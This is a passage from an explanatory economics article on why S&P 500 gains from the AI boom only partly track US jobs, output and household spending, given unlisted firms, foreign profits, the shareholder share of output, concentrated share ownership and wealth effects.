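S&P's membership rules exclude local bookkeeping firms, family-owned supermarket chains and foreign chipmakers such as TSMC and SK Hynix. They also exclude private AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, whose rising value affects the index mainly through stakes held by Alphabet, Amazon and other listed companies. Under the normal rules, a developer that goes public while losing money cannot join until it makes a profit.

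Only 3,618 of almost 6 million American firms were listed on a stock exchange in 2016. Schlingemann and Stulz (2020), in *Have Exchange-Listed Firms Become Less Important for the Economy?*, found that listed companies employed 41.4% of private-sector workers outside farming in 1973 but only 29.0% in 2019, the last year of the data. Even if that figure has since risen by five points, about two-thirds of these workers are at companies with no share price.

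To estimate output, the economists added each company's operating income to its estimated labor costs, since few companies report what they pay their staff. By this measure, listed companies outside finance produced the equivalent of about 21% of GDP in 2019. Including banks and insurers probably raises the figure to at least a quarter. These shares of jobs and output are upper bounds, because the company data include workers and production in other countries.

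Much of the decline in listed companies' share of jobs came from the shift toward services. In 2019, listed companies accounted for 79.6% of manufacturing jobs but only 3.6% of education and health jobs. In the published 2022 version of their paper, Schlingemann and Stulz also attribute the decline to factory production moving abroad. Law firms rarely go public, partly because their main assets are lawyers, who can leave. If AI makes law firms and hospitals more productive, share indexes will therefore leave out most of the gain.

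Unlisted companies also make up a much smaller share of corporate value than of jobs. According to the Federal Reserve, publicly traded corporations were worth $83.1 trillion at the end of 2025. Closely held corporations, which have few owners and no public share price, were worth $13.2 trillion, or 14% of the total. These figures leave out partnerships and other unincorporated businesses.

Even among listed companies, market value has become a poor guide to employment. In most years of the 1970s and early 1980s, differences in employee numbers explained more than half the variation in companies' market values. In three of the four years to 2019, they explained less than a fifth. Schlingemann and Stulz found no similar long-term decline in the link between market value and output. A cap-weighted index is therefore a worse guide to which companies employ Americans than to which companies produce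 the country's output.

### Profits from other countries

Estimates usually put the foreign share of S&P 500 revenue at roughly 30% to 40%. The range is wide because many companies report sales only for broad regions, and some report where they billed a customer rather than where the customer used the product.

US GDP covers production inside the United States, whoever owns the business, while index profits cover the worldwide business of companies based there. If a company makes a profit of $60 at home and $40 abroad, a 20% rise in its foreign profits raises its total by 8%, even if its American business doesn't grow. When a Japanese carmaker expands a factory in Kentucky, it adds to US output but not to S&P 500 profits.

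Exchange rates can also change reported profits. If the euro rises from $1.10 to $1.21, an American company whose European subsidiary earns €100 reports $121 of profit instead of $110, a 10% increase with no extra sales.

### Higher share values without higher output

Share prices can rise because owners receive more of what companies produce, even if companies produce no more. Schlingemann and Stulz show this by adding two terms to the Gordon growth model:

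share value = value added × shareholders' part × fraction paid out ÷ (discount rate − growth rate)

A company's value added, or its contribution to GDP, is its revenue minus what it pays other firms for materials and services. The first two rows of the table come from their example. All three rows assume that the company pays out half of the shareholders' part, that the discount rate is 10%, and that growth is 5%.

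| | Value added | Shareholders' part | Share value |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | $100 | 20% | $200 |
| Shareholders' part doubles | $100 | 40% | $400 |
| Shareholders' part doubles and output falls | $90 | 40% | $360 |

AI could cause such a shift. In the earlier example, AI cuts an insurer's costs, and the insurer doubles its profit by keeping its price at $110. If those costs are all wages, its workers receive $10 less per policy. The insurer's shares might double, while its value added stays at $110 per policy. National output rises only if the claims handlers who lose their jobs produce something elsewhere.

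Greenwald, Lettau and Ludvigson (2025), in *How the Wealth Was Won*, estimated how much of the US stock market's past growth came from shifts like this. Their model explains the value of corporate shares by economic growth, the division of corporate output between shareholders and others, interest rates, and the price of risk (the extra return investors demand for holding risky assets). They fitted the model to historical data and calculated how much each factor contributed.

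From 1989 to 2017, the value of corporate shares per person rose 7.2% a year after inflation, or roughly sevenfold. A shift of output to shareholders, mostly at the expense of workers' pay, accounted for 40% of the increase. Economic growth accounted for 25%, a lower price of risk for 21% and lower interest rates for 14%. Between 1952 and 1988, share values grew only a third as much, but economic growth accounted for more than 100% of the rise.

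The main objection is that these percentages depend on how long investors expected the higher profits to last, which nobody observes. In the earlier share example, a permanent rise in payments lifted the price about five times as much as a rise lasting five years. If investors in the 1990s thought that wages would soon catch up, the model attributes too much to the shift in income and too little to the price of risk, which it also has to infer. The word "reallocation" can also mislead, because some of the extra profit may be a return on software and research that companies had paid for earlier, and the same technology may have raised output while lowering workers' share of it.

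The result shows why a long rise in share prices is weak evidence of a matching rise in output, though it doesn't prove that shareholders gained only what workers lost. The data end before the AI boom. The rapid profit growth of 2026 doesn't establish whether income is again shifting from workers to shareholders, because S&P 500 profits include foreign earnings and gains on stakes in AI companies. Employee pay as a share of domestic corporate output would be a better measure.

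### Who owns the shares

In 2025, 56% of American families owned shares, including through funds and retirement accounts, down from 58% in 2022. Only 19% owned shares in individual companies directly, according to *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025* (Beren, 2026), which draws on the Federal Reserve's latest survey of family finances. The median direct holding was $30,000 and the average was $524,300, so a small number of families held most of the value of directly owned shares.

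The richest 1% of households held 50.9% of corporate shares and mutual funds in the second quarter of 2026, and the poorer half held 0.6%, according to International Business Times' *Wall Street Is Trading Near Record Highs* (2026). Households in the richer half but outside the richest tenth held 11.6% in the first quarter, down from 21.2% in 2002, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026).

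These figures are less precise than they look because the Federal Reserve surveys families only every three years and estimates the quarters after the latest survey included in the data. Its estimate of the poorer half's share fell from 1.1% in the first quarter to 0.6% three months later, probably more because of updated data than widespread selling. The Fed's *Distributional Financial Accounts* also count shares in private corporations, which probably makes ownership look more concentrated than it is for listed companies alone.

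Pensions spread ownership more widely. According to the Federal Reserve, the richest 1% hold about 12% of the money in defined-contribution plans such as 401(k)s, where workers' savings rise and fall with their investments. The Federal Reserve estimates that they hold about 7% of defined-benefit pensions, which promise a set income in retirement. But a teacher with such a pension usually gets the same payment whether or not Nvidia's shares rise. The gain goes first to the pension fund and may let the employer contribute less. For this reason, the Federal Reserve doesn't count the investments of defined-benefit funds as households' own assets.

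Foreign investors held $20.5 trillion of US shares at the end of 2025, equal to about a quarter of the value of publicly traded US companies. A large part of the gains from rising US share prices therefore goes to foreign investors, just as American investors gain when TSMC's shares rise.

### Following a $1 trillion gain

Shareholders who feel richer may spend more, which economists call the wealth effect. Restaurants and travel companies can therefore gain from the AI boom without using AI or supplying a data center. Peck and Phillips (2026), in *AI wealth effect*, cite Federal Reserve research estimating that people spend about one cent more for each dollar of stock market gains. They attribute this small response to the large share of gains that goes to wealthy people, who tend to spend less of each extra dollar.

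Suppose US share values rise by $1 trillion and foreign investors receive a quarter of the gain. The table divides the remaining $750 billion among about 130 million American households according to the Fed's ownership shares, and assumes every group spends one cent of each dollar gained.

| Households by wealth | Share of holdings | Total gain | Gain per household | Extra spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
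| Richest 1% | 50.9% | $382 billion | $294,000 | $3.8 billion |
| Next 9% | 36.9% | $277 billion | $24,000 | $2.8 billion |
| Next 40% | 11.6% | $87 billion | $1,700 | $0.9 billion |
| Poorer half | 0.6% | $4.5 billion | $70 | less than $0.1 billion |
| All | 100% | $750 billion | $5,800 | $7.5 billion |

The extra $7.5 billion is less than 0.04% of the roughly $21 trillion that American consumers spend in a year. Poorer households probably spend more than a cent of each dollar they gain, but they own very few shares. If the poorer half spent ten cents instead of one, total spending would rise by only another $0.4 billion.

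The table's ownership shares exclude retirement accounts, so it overstates the gain going to the richest 1% and understates the gain to the middle. It also counts everything that American institutions own as household wealth, although some of it belongs to defined-benefit pension funds.

The wealth effect depends on the total value of shares, not on how many companies gain. A $1 trillion rise at Nvidia adds as much to wealth as a $1 trillion rise spread across the other companies in the index. In October 2026, gains spread to most companies in the S&P 500, but the cap-weighted index fell, so shareholders' total wealth fell slightly.

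### How much spending depends on share prices

According to Peck and Phillips, households' share holdings rose from $63 trillion to $74 trillion in the second quarter of 2026, the largest quarterly gain on record in dollars. If households spend an extra cent a year for each dollar gained, that would raise annual consumer spending by about $110 billion, or 0.5%.

Krishna Guha, head of economics at the investment bank Evercore ISI, thinks the effect is larger and attributes half of the growth in consumer spending to gains in wealth. Bigot and Espic reached a similar result for 2025, when consumer spending grew 2% and households' net worth rose 5% after inflation, according to Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026). Their estimate allows high- and low-income households to respond differently.

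If half of the 2025 growth came from wealth, households spent between two and three cents of each dollar gained. That calculation uses total household wealth of about $174 trillion, derived from CBS News figures on the richest 1%. The higher response is plausible, partly because net worth also includes homes, and people may spend housing gains more readily than stock market gains. But people also spend more when they expect better pay, and the same optimism can raise share prices. An estimate that doesn't separate this optimism from gains in wealth will overstate the effect of wealth on spending.

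Bank account data provide some support for a wealth effect. The share of people who withdraw more from their investment accounts than they put in has doubled since 2019, according to JPMorgan Chase records that Peck and Phillips describe. Higher-income people aged 65 and over led the increase. But some of them may have retired, and would have drawn on their savings even if share prices had stayed flat.

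A fall in share prices would instead reduce household spending. If households' $74 trillion of shares lost 20% of their value, they would be $14.8 trillion poorer. If they spent one cent less a year for each dollar lost, their spending would fall by about $150 billion a year, which is 0.7% of their spending and about 0.5% of GDP. At 2.4 cents, the cut would be about $355 billion a year, a little over 1% of GDP. Much of the cut would fall on shops, hotels and other businesses that had little to do with AI, although some of it would reduce imports instead of domestic output.

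The economy would slow even if household wealth only stopped growing. Econbrowser calculated in August that if household wealth, adjusted for inflation, ended 2026 no higher than it began, consumer spending growth would be about one percentage point lower and GDP growth about two-thirds of a point lower. A fall of around 7% in the S&P 500 between June and December would be enough to cause that.

Shares have also become a larger part of American household wealth. They made up a record 33% of it at the end of 2025, compared with about 27% at the height of the dot-com boom in early 2000, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026). A 10% fall in share prices would therefore have reduced household wealth by about 3.3% at the end of 2025, compared with about 2.7% in early 2000.
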